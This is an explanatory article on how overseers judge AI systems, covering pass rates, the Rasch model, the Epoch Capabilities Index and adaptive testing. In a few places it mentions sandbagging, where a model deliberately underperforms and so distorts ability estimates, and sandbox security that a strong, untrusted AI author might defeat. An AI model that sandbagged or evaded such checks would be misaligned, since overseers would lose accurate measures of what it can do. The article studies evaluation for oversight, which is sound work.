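# Should AI overseers model the ability of the system they are judging?

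## Why is a score not enough to judge an AI system?

AI oversight is the practice of judging what an AI system does in order to grade, train, release or restrict it. The overseer may be a person, such as an engineer who reviews code that a language model wrote, or a language model, called an AI judge. The system is the AI being judged. An overseer usually gives the system a set of tasks or questions, called items, and marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. The system's pass rate is the share of items it passes, or the share of repeated attempts at a single item that succeed.

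Nearly all current AI evaluations report simple averages. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that people read these averages as direct measurements of what a system can do, when they are inferences that rest on an unstated theory of capability.

Researchers study the harder cases under the name "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Only the later definition includes a claim about the system's ability, and whether an overseer needs such a claim is disputed.

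### One failure, three explanations

When a student fails a mathematics exam, the exam may have been unusually hard, the student may be weak at mathematics, or the student may not have tried. Weiner (1979), in *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*, used nearly the same example and named four causes that people commonly give for success and failure: ability, effort, task difficulty and luck. Which cause we choose affects what we should expect next. Weiner classed ability and task difficulty as stable, so a failure caused by either will probably recur on a similar exam, but effort can change from one exam to the next.

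Suppose a developer asks a language model to fix a bug in a large program, and the modified program fails its tests. The bug may be one that very few systems could have found, or this system may be poor at following long programs. It may also have been able to fix the bug but performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. The developer would try an easier bug in the first case, switch to another system in the second, and investigate this one in the third.

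Luck is the easiest of Weiner's causes to deal with. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so the overseer can repeat the item and look at the pass rate. Repetition does not distinguish between the other three causes, because a model could fail the same item a hundred times through low ability, low effort or the difficulty of the task.

An average score mixes a system's ability with the difficulty of the questions it happened to get, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) call this confounding in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* and give two examples. Hospitals cannot share patient data, so evaluators may test one model on one hospital's cases and a second model on another's, and the gap between the two averages may come from the patients. In security testing, testers often adjust the difficulty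 of their attacks as they go to break the particular model they are testing, so two models' rates of successful attack come from different tests.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, long used in educational testing, that separates ability from difficulty. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, these models take a table of results, with systems on one side and items on the other, and infer the ability of the systems and the difficulty of the items together, on a common scale. The simplest is the Rasch model. In it, the chance of a pass depends only on ability minus difficulty:

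P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An item's difficulty is the ability level at which a system has a 50% chance of passing it. A system's ability is estimated, and it determines how likely the system is to pass items of a given difficulty. Both are measured in logits. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7, so a system one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a system two logits above passes it 88% of the time.

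An overseer who knows the difficulty of the items can run the formula backwards, writing p for the pass rate:

ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p))

A pass rate alone can't determine both a system's ability and the difficulty of its items. A rate of 80% means only that the system's ability is 1.39 logits above the difficulty of the items. A system with ability 0.39 scores 80% on items of difficulty −1, and a far stronger system with ability 3.39 scores 80% on items of difficulty +2.

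### A lower score from the abler system

Take two systems that met different items. System A passes 80% of a set in which every item has difficulty −1. System B passes 50% of a set in which every item has difficulty +1. A's ability is −1 + ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.39. B's is 1 + ln(0.5/0.5), which is 1.0. So B is the abler system, although its score is thirty points lower. The model also gives the pass rates that nobody observed:

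| System | Items of difficulty −1 | Items of difficulty +1 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (observed) | 35% (predicted) | 0.39 |
| B | 88% (predicted) | 50% (observed) | 1.0 |

B's odds of passing are about 1.85 times A's in both columns, and the ratio would be the same on any other item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) stresses this property of the Rasch model. The item's difficulty cancels out when one compares two systems on the same item.

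If system A scores 80% and system B scores 50% on harder items, B is the abler system only if its items are more than 1.39 logits harder than A's. A low score on hard items therefore doesn't show which system is abler until someone has measured how much harder the items are. If the gap is above 1.39 logits, an overseer who has to place tighter restrictions on the abler system, and who goes by the scores, will restrict the wrong one.

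The example assumes that the difficulties are known, and estimating them takes results from many systems. It also assumes that neither system held back. The Rasch model has no term for effort, so withheld effort lowers the estimated ability. If B had deliberately passed only 30% of its set, the same calculation would have given it an ability of 0.15, below A's.

The problem also depends on the two systems having met different items. In the Rasch model, the total number of passes contains all the information the answers give about ability, as Truong and Koyejo prove, so systems that took the same test rank in the same order by score and by ability. Simulations by Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, are consistent with this. When every simulated system met every item, ranking by average reproduced the true order perfectly. Kang then simulated eight security products against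 six types of attack, left out a third of the pairings, and gave some weak products mostly easy attacks. The correlation between the ranking by average and the true ranking fell to 0.81, and the product that was truly third ranked first. Item response theory recovered the right order, but this was a very favourable test because Kang generated the data from the same kind of model used to estimate ability, so the damage to the averages is the more solid finding.

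Truong and colleagues used real results from 172 language models on 22 datasets. For each dataset, they drew fifty hard and fifty easy subsets of 100 questions each and scored a model whose results had not been used to estimate question difficulty. The Rasch estimates from the subsets stayed consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the subset averages were often far from it. The paper also reports that an average score from one set of questions predicts passes and failures on another set no better than chance. This follows from using the average this way, because it assigns every new question the same probability and so can't identify which ones the system will fail.

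Some models in the family, unlike the Rasch model, give some items more weight than others. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two language models with the same accuracy, 83.3%, but estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder items, which in that test also separated strong systems from weak ones more sharply. The Rasch model would have given both the same ability if they had answered the same items. This illustrates Jo and Wilson's warning that the estimate depends on which theory of capability the evaluator picked, which a reader can't tell from the number alone.

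### Three uses of an oversight signal

Whether any of this matters depends on how the overseer uses the pass or failure. The overseer may use it to judge one output, to draw a conclusion about the system, or as a reward in training.

A verdict on one output answers a narrow question, such as whether this proof is valid or this patch works. Mathematics has the cleanest cases. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI formulated its September 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, entirely in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to check a proof whose author may be trying to cheat, and it treats unreviewed AI proofs as belonging to this category. A trusted person writes a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the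 untrusted author submits a completed version. A tool then confirms that the two statements match exactly, including the definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written checkers accept it.

That procedure doesn't require an estimate of the author's ability. Before the check, the author's ability and the theorem's difficulty together determine how likely the proof is to be right. But if the check never makes mistakes, a proof that passes is correct, however hard the theorem is and whether its author succeeds nine times in ten or once in a million.

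Real checks are reliable only under certain conditions. The Lean manual lists those that remain even under its strictest procedure, including that the checkers do not all share a bug, that the isolated environment in which the tool builds the proof is secure, and that the theorem as written is the one people meant. Whether the security condition holds can depend on the ability of the proof's author, since an environment that is secure against a weak author might not be secure against a very strong one. Most work that overseers judge has no such checker. When a check can err, how far anyone should believe the result depends partly on how likely the system was to be right before the check.

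Someone deciding whether to release an AI system wants to know how it will do on items it hasn't been tested on, and marking its past outputs perfectly does not settle that. In the example of A and B, comparing the scores would mislead even if every mark were correct. Truong and Koyejo describe this as the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. To count as a measurement, a pass rate needs a similar account of how ability and difficulty produce passes.

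A reward also differs from a score because its purpose is to change the system. People seem to treat rewards separately from marks. In *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) asked twenty university students to play the teacher and give gold or red stars to imaginary pupils, based on each pupil's exam result, ability and effort. For the same result, the students were kinder to pupils who had tried and to pupils of low ability. Eighteen high-school students and a group of student teachers also favoured effort, but only the student teachers made the same allowance for low ability. The experiments show that people can agree completely on a mark and still disagree about the reward. However, they record what people think pupils deserve, so they don't show which rewards would train an AI system best.

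Rewards can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with overseers who misread what the system did and so reward behaviour that only looks good. It proposes modelling the overseer's beliefs about what the system did and interpreting the feedback as a response to those beliefs.

### Three positions

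One position is that an overseer should always model the system's ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) provides a natural framework for this, because it calculates how likely oversight is to succeed from how capable the overseer and the system each are. On that view, an overseer who has no idea how capable the system is also has no idea how reliable the oversight is.

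The best argument for the opposite position, judging the output alone, is that evaluators who believe a system is highly competent may defer to it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern and describes the ideal judge of a debate between AI models as one who has no prior leaning and does not know which side the model favours. In one of the paper's experiments, people grew more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. However, all the participants knew that the system was usually right, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from that knowledge. By contrast, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch AI systems' errors, and proposes that people supervise AI agents while they work. This is an argument against looking only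 at outputs, but not for estimating ability.

A middle position is that an overseer should model ability for some uses and not for others. The overseer wouldn't need an ability estimate to give a verdict backed by a near-certain check, but would need one to draw conclusions about systems that have been tested on different items. Rewards could be set with or without one. This position assumes that overseers can tell when a check is close enough to certain, and that someone who has estimated a system's ability for one purpose can keep the estimate from influencing their verdict on its next output.

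## How can ability be separated from difficulty, and how many tests does it take?

The comparison of systems A and B assumed that the difficulty of each item was known. An overseer usually has only a table of passes and failures, and must estimate both ability and difficulty from it. Item response theory can do this, but only if the systems were tested on enough of the same items.

### Why results alone do not fix the scale

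If an analyst using the Rasch model adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so does every predicted pass rate. The analyst therefore cannot tell the two sets of values apart, however many results there are, which statisticians call an identification problem. This problem is harmless if every system is on the same scale, because the analyst can choose a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0, and measure every ability relative to it.

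The problem becomes serious when two groups of systems have taken entirely different items. Suppose system A took only the easy set, system B took only the hard set, and no other system took both. The analyst can then add 2 to A and its items while leaving B and its items alone:

| | Ability of A | Difficulty of A's items | Ability of B | Difficulty of B's items | Predicted pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
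| Version 1 | 0.39 | −1 | 1.0 | +1 | A 80%, B 50% |
| Version 2 | 2.39 | +1 | 1.0 | +1 | A 80%, B 50% |

Both versions fit the results perfectly. In version 1, B is more able than A by 0.61 logits, while in version 2, A is more able than B by 1.39. Testing A on more items from its own set would make the 80% figure more precise, but it wouldn't help to choose between the versions.

To compare A and B, the overseer can give them some of the same items or find another system that has taken both sets. Suppose system C passes 73% of A's items and 27% of B's. C's ability is then 1 logit above the difficulty of A's items and 1 logit below that of B's, so B's items are 2 logits harder. That is more than the 1.39 logits needed for B to be the more able system.

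The strength of this link depends on how many items C answered. With 50 items from each set, the estimated gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.45 logits. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, so A could still be the more able system. With 200 items from each set, the interval shrinks to about 1.6 to 2.4, which rules out A being more able if we treat the pass rates of A and B as exact.

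The link also assumes that C was equally able on both occasions. If C's developer gave it better tools for B's items, those items will look easier than they are, and B will look weaker. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found differences of this kind when they combined results from two public leaderboards on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Ability estimates shifted systematically between the leaderboards' testing procedures.

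### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI puts whole benchmarks (published sets of test items) on one scale by using AI systems that have been tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index as a single capability scale built from 41 benchmarks.

A common scale is useful because old and new AI models rarely take the same tests. A model from 2019 would score zero on today's hard mathematics problems, and a recent model would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would hold. An old model and a new one don't need to share a benchmark as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them, although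 each link adds some error.

The index treats each benchmark roughly as item response theory treats an item. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To make sure that the benchmarks overlapped, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range are less useful for placing a model, because very different capabilities can all produce a score close to 0% or 100%.

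When the formula includes a slope, both the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix two values. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them.

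Ho and colleagues checked the scale against a measure they had not used to build it, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. The median single benchmark with enough data to compare explained 62%, so combining benchmarks added information. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable because few models had done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks were. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities, a simplification they do not believe is literally true.

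### From a table of results to estimates

Estimation starts with a response table, in which the cell for a given system and item holds 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or nothing if the system wasn't tested on the item. For any guess at the abilities and difficulties, the Rasch formula gives the probability of the result in each filled cell. The product of these probabilities is called the likelihood. The analyst searches for the abilities and difficulties that maximize it, which are the ones that make the actual results most probable.

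If a system passes three of five items whose difficulties are known to be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the likelihood is highest at an ability of about 0.59. At that ability, the five predicted chances of a pass add up to 3. In general, the best estimate of ability under the Rasch model is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Five items give only a very rough estimate, with a standard error of about 1.1 logits.

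When the difficulties are unknown too, the analyst can alternate between the two sets of unknowns. Takayama and Shimizu set out the steps:

1. Start with rough values for all the abilities and items.
2. Hold the items fixed and find the best ability for each system.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best values for each item.
4. Shift and rescale everything so that the chosen zero point and unit still hold.
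5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

Truong and colleagues used a related procedure that averages over a bell-shaped distribution of possible abilities for each system, rather than settling on a single ability, while it estimates the difficulties. With either procedure, the overseer can then hold the difficulties fixed and estimate a new system's ability from its answers alone, as in the five-item example. Researchers call the step that estimates the difficulties calibration, and the systems used in it calibration systems.

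### Items that separate systems more sharply

The Rasch model assumes that a logit of extra ability helps equally on every item. Real items differ. A system may pass an ambiguous or mislabelled question for reasons that have little to do with ability. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a discrimination, written a, as well as a difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

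When a = 1, this is the Rasch model. A system one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 62% of the time if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2.

The slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index plays the same part for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
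|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model must gain about 35 capability points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level more sharply, but WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on a weighted count of passes, with each item weighted by its discrimination. Systems that pass the same number of items can therefore get different ability estimates.

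The extra parameter is useful only if there are enough systems to estimate it. Truong and colleagues used 172 language models to compare the Rasch model with the two-parameter model and a third version that also allows for lucky guesses. They found that neither predicted passes and failures better than the Rasch model, and they suggest that there were too few systems.

### Few systems and many items

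Educational tests often have thousands of test takers and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI evaluations have many questions and few systems taking them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items with results from 12 language models. Twelve passes and failures can form only 4,096 patterns, so in a complete table of that size many items must have identical results, and no method that uses only the results can tell them apart. The Rasch model makes even fewer distinctions between items, because it uses only the number of systems that passed each one, which can take 13 values.

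The shortage affects items much more than systems. An overseer learns about a system from the items it answered, and about an item from the systems that answered it. Zhou and colleagues used the standard method to estimate the abilities of their 12 models from two separate halves of the test data, and got almost the same ranking both times. The method was much worse at predicting individual answers. It got 72% of them right, compared with 80% for a neural network that estimated the same kinds of quantities.

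*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that even 30 systems are too few to estimate item properties well. In the most favourable case, where an item's difficulty matches the ability of all 30 systems, the standard error of its estimated difficulty would still be about 0.37 logits. Any evaluator can run the check that Jiang and colleagues recommend, which is to simulate new results from the fitted model, estimate everything again, and compare the new estimates with the values used in the simulation.

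Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same system many times reduces the noise in its result on an item but doesn't create another independent test taker. Repeated runs therefore can't replace testing more systems. A system might fail an item a hundred times because of a gap in its own training, even though the item is easy for most other systems.

Analysts usually deal with the shortage by adding priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that carry less weight as results accumulate. If a system passes all five items in the earlier example, the likelihood keeps rising as the ability rises, so the best estimate without a prior is infinite. With a prior that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is about 1.4. Without a prior, there is also no finite estimate of difficulty for an item that every system passes, or of discrimination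 for an item that happens to separate the stronger systems perfectly from the weaker ones.

Discrimination estimates are especially prone to this because the highest ones are partly due to chance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. When the fit included priors, they kept 68%.

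Priors can mislead an overseer because they pull every estimate towards the average of the systems already seen, and the system that most needs careful judgement may be far from that average. The pull weakens with each informative item the system answers.

A question's difficulty is harder to estimate when no system has answered it yet. Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict difficulty from a question's text, and on their datasets the predictions fit nearly as well as difficulties estimated from results. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the arbitrary question labels in their neural network with information about the wording, accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. They argue that questions with similar wording need not be similarly difficult. However, they already had results for their questions, while Truong and colleagues wanted difficulties for questions without any. For a question that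 no system has attempted, a prediction from its text may be the best an overseer can get.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The questions came close to their targets, but the same text-based predictor supplied the difficulties, so this test would miss any consistent error in the predictor. In a better test, 35 language models answered original and generated questions. For the eight models kept out of calibration, ability estimates from the two kinds of question correlated at about 0.81.

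### When the average is good enough

If every system answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the systems in the same order as their average scores. For example, Truong and colleagues report in a blog post that ability and average score had a correlation of 0.99 and gave identical rankings on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments.

The two-parameter model can change the order, but usually only slightly when the table is complete. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to six safety benchmarks, where a pass usually means a safe response and "ability" means how readily an AI model gives one. The rank correlation between ability and average score, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

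Spagliardi and colleagues do report an advantage for item response theory at the top of the scale. On a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and the estimated abilities of these 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from converting percentages to logits. A model that scored 95.7% gave 43 unsafe responses and a model that scored 99.9% gave one, and those two scores are 3.8 logits apart. The number of unsafe responses shows the difference between them without item response theory.

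The case for modelling difficulty is much stronger when the table of results has gaps. Kang also simulated ten systems and ten items, varying the share of missing results from none to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 logits. The rank correlation between average scores and true abilities fell as low as 0.24 when weaker systems tended to be tested on easier items, but never below 0.77 when the gaps were random. With abilities estimated by item response theory, the correlation stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

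The two-parameter model generated these data, so they again suited item response theory. Real AI systems may have uneven strengths that no single ability can represent. Each simulated system also attempted each of its items 100 times, which removed most of the noise.

Kang recommends averages when at least 95% of the table is full and the items are of similar difficulty, and item response theory otherwise. The reason for the gaps also matters, because missing results are unlikely to be random if a developer chooses which ones to publish.

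Kang's simulations required each system to have results on at least two items and each item to have results from at least three systems. Those minimums do not guarantee a common scale. Six systems could split into two groups of three, each with its own items, and still satisfy both. The problem is easy to miss when the software uses a prior that abilities centre on 0, because it would centre each group near 0 and rank all six systems together, even though no results compare the two groups. An overseer should therefore check that a chain of shared items connects all the systems before trusting the ranking.

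### Choosing the most informative item

Once items have difficulties, the overseer can choose them to suit the system. An item that a system is almost certain to pass teaches the overseer little, and so does an item it is almost certain to fail. Fisher information measures how much, on average, the result of an item narrows the estimate of ability. In the Rasch model, with p as the chance of a pass, it is

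information = p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

With 25 items matched to the system's ability, the total is 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 and the standard error is 0.4 logits. Items that are too easy are much less efficient:

| How far the items are below the system's ability | Chance of a pass | Information per item | Standard error after 25 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.4 |
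|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.250 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 1 logit | 73% | 0.197 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 2 logits | 88% | 0.105 | 0.62 | 60 |
| 3 logits | 95% | 0.045 | 0.94 | 139 |

Items that are too hard give the same figures as items that are too easy by the same amounts. A mismatch of one logit requires only seven extra items, so difficulty needn't match ability exactly. Even with perfect matching, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

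In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the probability of a correct answer. An item with twice the discrimination therefore gives as much information as four ordinary items, provided its difficulty is close to the system's ability.

Adaptive testing uses these formulas to choose items one at a time:

1. Start with a guess at the system's ability, usually the average of the calibration systems.
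2. Calculate the information that each unused item would give at the current estimate.
3. Give the system the item with the most information, and mark the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the first estimate is 0, the prior is the bell curve used above, and all items are equally discriminating. The system gets an item of difficulty 0 and passes, which raises the estimate to 0.40. The next item has a difficulty of about 0.40. A second pass would raise the estimate to 0.74, and a failure would lower it to 0.07. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate.

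### Why an adaptive score stays flat

A successful adaptive test holds the pass rate near 50% for every system, which makes the pass rate useless as a measure of ability. Suppose a developer tests a system each month during training. In January its ability is −1, so the test settles on items of difficulty −1 and the system passes about half. By June its ability is 2, so the test settles on items of difficulty 2 and the system again passes about half. Its raw scores have stayed flat, even though its odds of passing any given item have risen about twentyfold.

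The improvement shows up in the difficulty of the items, because at a pass rate of 50% the formula makes ability equal to difficulty. An overseer who keeps only the pass rates therefore can't measure ability. Likewise, if security testers make their attacks harder as a model improves, a constant rate of successful attacks doesn't mean the model has stayed the same.

Scores on ordinary tests can also go flat while ability rises, because the system has already passed nearly everything it is going to pass. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the language model OLMo2-7B throughout its training on random selections of 500 items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Accuracy showed no consistent improvement over the last 30% of training. When the 500 items were chosen adaptively instead, estimated ability kept rising to the end, because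 the adaptive test gave more weight to items that were still hard for the model.

### How many items does adaptive testing save?

The number of questions an adaptive test saves depends on the method it is compared with. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 systems and compared adaptive selection with random selection from the same bank of questions. The target was 95% reliability, meaning that measurement error accounts for only 5% of the variation in estimated ability. Adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions on average across the datasets, and 86% fewer in the best case. Adaptive selection also needed a large bank, because a small one ran out of well-matched questions before the test reached the target.

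These simulated systems had a single ability, as the Rasch model assumes, so the figures are probably optimistic for real ones. The best case also depends on how badly the random questions matched the system's ability. In the Rasch model, an overseer saves roughly 86% by replacing items that are 3.3 logits too easy or too hard with perfectly matched ones. The saving is much smaller if the bank's items already suit the system. Truong and colleagues also tried the method on one real model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose results had not been used to estimate difficulty. Over the first 200 questions from Civil Comments, adaptive selection came considerably closer than random selection to the ability estimated from the full set.

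Hofmann and colleagues ran a larger test on real systems. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, combines the two-parameter model with adaptive selection. They estimated the properties of the items from 102 language models, and then tested six others at between 61 and 94 points during their training. To judge the results, they used performance on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. The table gives the average error in rank, so lower is better:

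| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, average score | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating ability, and adaptive selection added a smaller gain that had almost disappeared by 500 items. Adaptive selection did more to reduce noise, which Hofmann and colleagues measured as how much the results varied from one point in training to the next. With 500 items, this variation was 4.9 for the adaptive test, against 10.2 for the average score and 10.9 for ability estimated from random items. An overseer who wants to know whether a system has changed since last week may therefore benefit from adaptive testing even when there is money for hundreds of items.

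Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. Samples of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average when chosen at random and 0.01 when chosen adaptively. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so they usually score too low on the information formula to be selected.

The number of items needed can change as a model trains. In one experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a test of fixed length would have used too many items at the first stage or been too imprecise at the second.

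Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety benchmarks. In each trial they set aside ten models, estimated the properties of the items from the rest, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ranking of the ten by their full scores. The target was a rank correlation of 0.90. The last column gives the largest test they tried at which adaptive selection still beat random selection:

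| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed to reach 0.90 | Adaptive selection ahead up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 38 items |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 260 items |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 9 items |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 68 items |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 63 items |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 234 items |

The adaptive test's reduction in items from the full benchmark ranged from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AIR-Bench. Much of this reduction comes from using a short test, however the overseer picks the items. On AIR-Bench, random selection had caught up by about 50 items, still less than 1% of the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items, which the adaptive test uses up quickly and a larger random sample starts to include by chance. Fonseca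 Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of 192 models. About ten adaptive items were enough for several safety benchmarks, but by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of eight.

HarmBench and SafetyBench are exceptions. On HarmBench, random selection was already as good as adaptive selection at 17 items. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection was well ahead at 19 items, but random selection reached the target at about 556 items, while adaptive selection still hadn't reached it at 3,000. One possible reason is that only 19 models were available to estimate the properties of 11,435 items, so adaptive selection may have favoured items that just happened to look good at distinguishing between models. That can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive selection worked on WMDP with equally few models.

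None of these savings include the cost of calibration. For AIR-Bench, 72 models had to answer all 5,694 items before anyone could build the six-item test. An evaluator who had to pay for those answers would need to test about 72 new models to recover the money. Spagliardi and colleagues avoided most of this cost by using published results. They recommend the method for benchmarks that evaluators will use repeatedly, and suggest running the whole benchmark for a single evaluation.

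They also tested fixed short sets, with items chosen to be informative but the same for every model. These saved between 80% and 99.8% on the benchmarks where the method helped, close to the adaptive figures. Adaptive scores are comparable only if the estimated difficulties are right. An overseer who doubts those estimates has a reason to use a fixed set, because every system answers the same items and their plain scores can be compared without them.

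### Systems stronger than the calibration systems

Adaptive testing is weakest for a system that is more capable than all the calibration systems. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the items no calibration system passed all get practically the same maximum difficulty. Some may be only slightly too hard for those systems and others far too hard, but the results can't distinguish them. A stronger system soon reaches these items, and the test can no longer match difficulty to ability.

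An overseer can tell that a test has run out of harder items when the pass rate climbs above 50%. If the system passes all 25 of 25 items at the top of the scale, the overseer can be 95% confident that its ability is at least about 2 logits above their difficulty, assuming that the Rasch model holds and the difficulty is right. The results set no upper limit on the system's ability. To find one, the overseer needs harder items, and some systems must answer both the old items and the new ones so that the two sets share a scale.

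## Is one number an adequate model of an AI system's ability?

The methods described so far give each system a single ability. They rest on four assumptions:

- **One dimension:** the same ability governs success on every item.
- **Independence:** once the overseer knows a system's ability, its result on one item gives no further clue to its result on another.
- **Stability:** the ability stays the same when the wording, the setting or the date changes.
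- **Representative systems:** items that were hard for the calibration systems are also hard for the system under test.

### Two planning abilities

When a system does well on some planning tasks and badly on others, the second group may be harder, or the system may lack an ability that those tasks require. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which explanation fits better. Their benchmark had 1,040 items of eight kinds, such as listing the actions available in a situation or working out whether any sequence of actions leads to a goal. Eleven open-weight language models answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and most also worked through the items in software that let them keep notes in files.

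Huang and colleagues then fitted models with one to four abilities. In one version the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In the other version an item requires all of them, and the chances multiply. With two abilities, that gives

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability₁ − difficulty₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(ability₂ − difficulty₂))

Suppose a system is 3 logits above an item's difficulty on the first ability and 1 logit below it on the second. Its chance of passing is 95% × 27%, or about 26%. Raising the first ability by another 3 logits would increase this only to 27%.

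The table compares the versions on answers not used to fit them, and on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

| Model | Held-out answers predicted correctly | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 21,460 |
| Two abilities that add up | 84.7% | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, both required | 86.1% | 21,408 |
| Three abilities, all required | 86.2% | 23,468 |
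| Four abilities, all required | 86.3% | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues chose the version with two required abilities. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is possible and what it changes, and structural enumeration covers which situations a plan can reach. Among the Qwen3.5 models, step-by-step reasoning was associated with a rise of 1.81 logits in operational reasoning and a fall of 0.39 in structural enumeration. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly different in structural enumeration.

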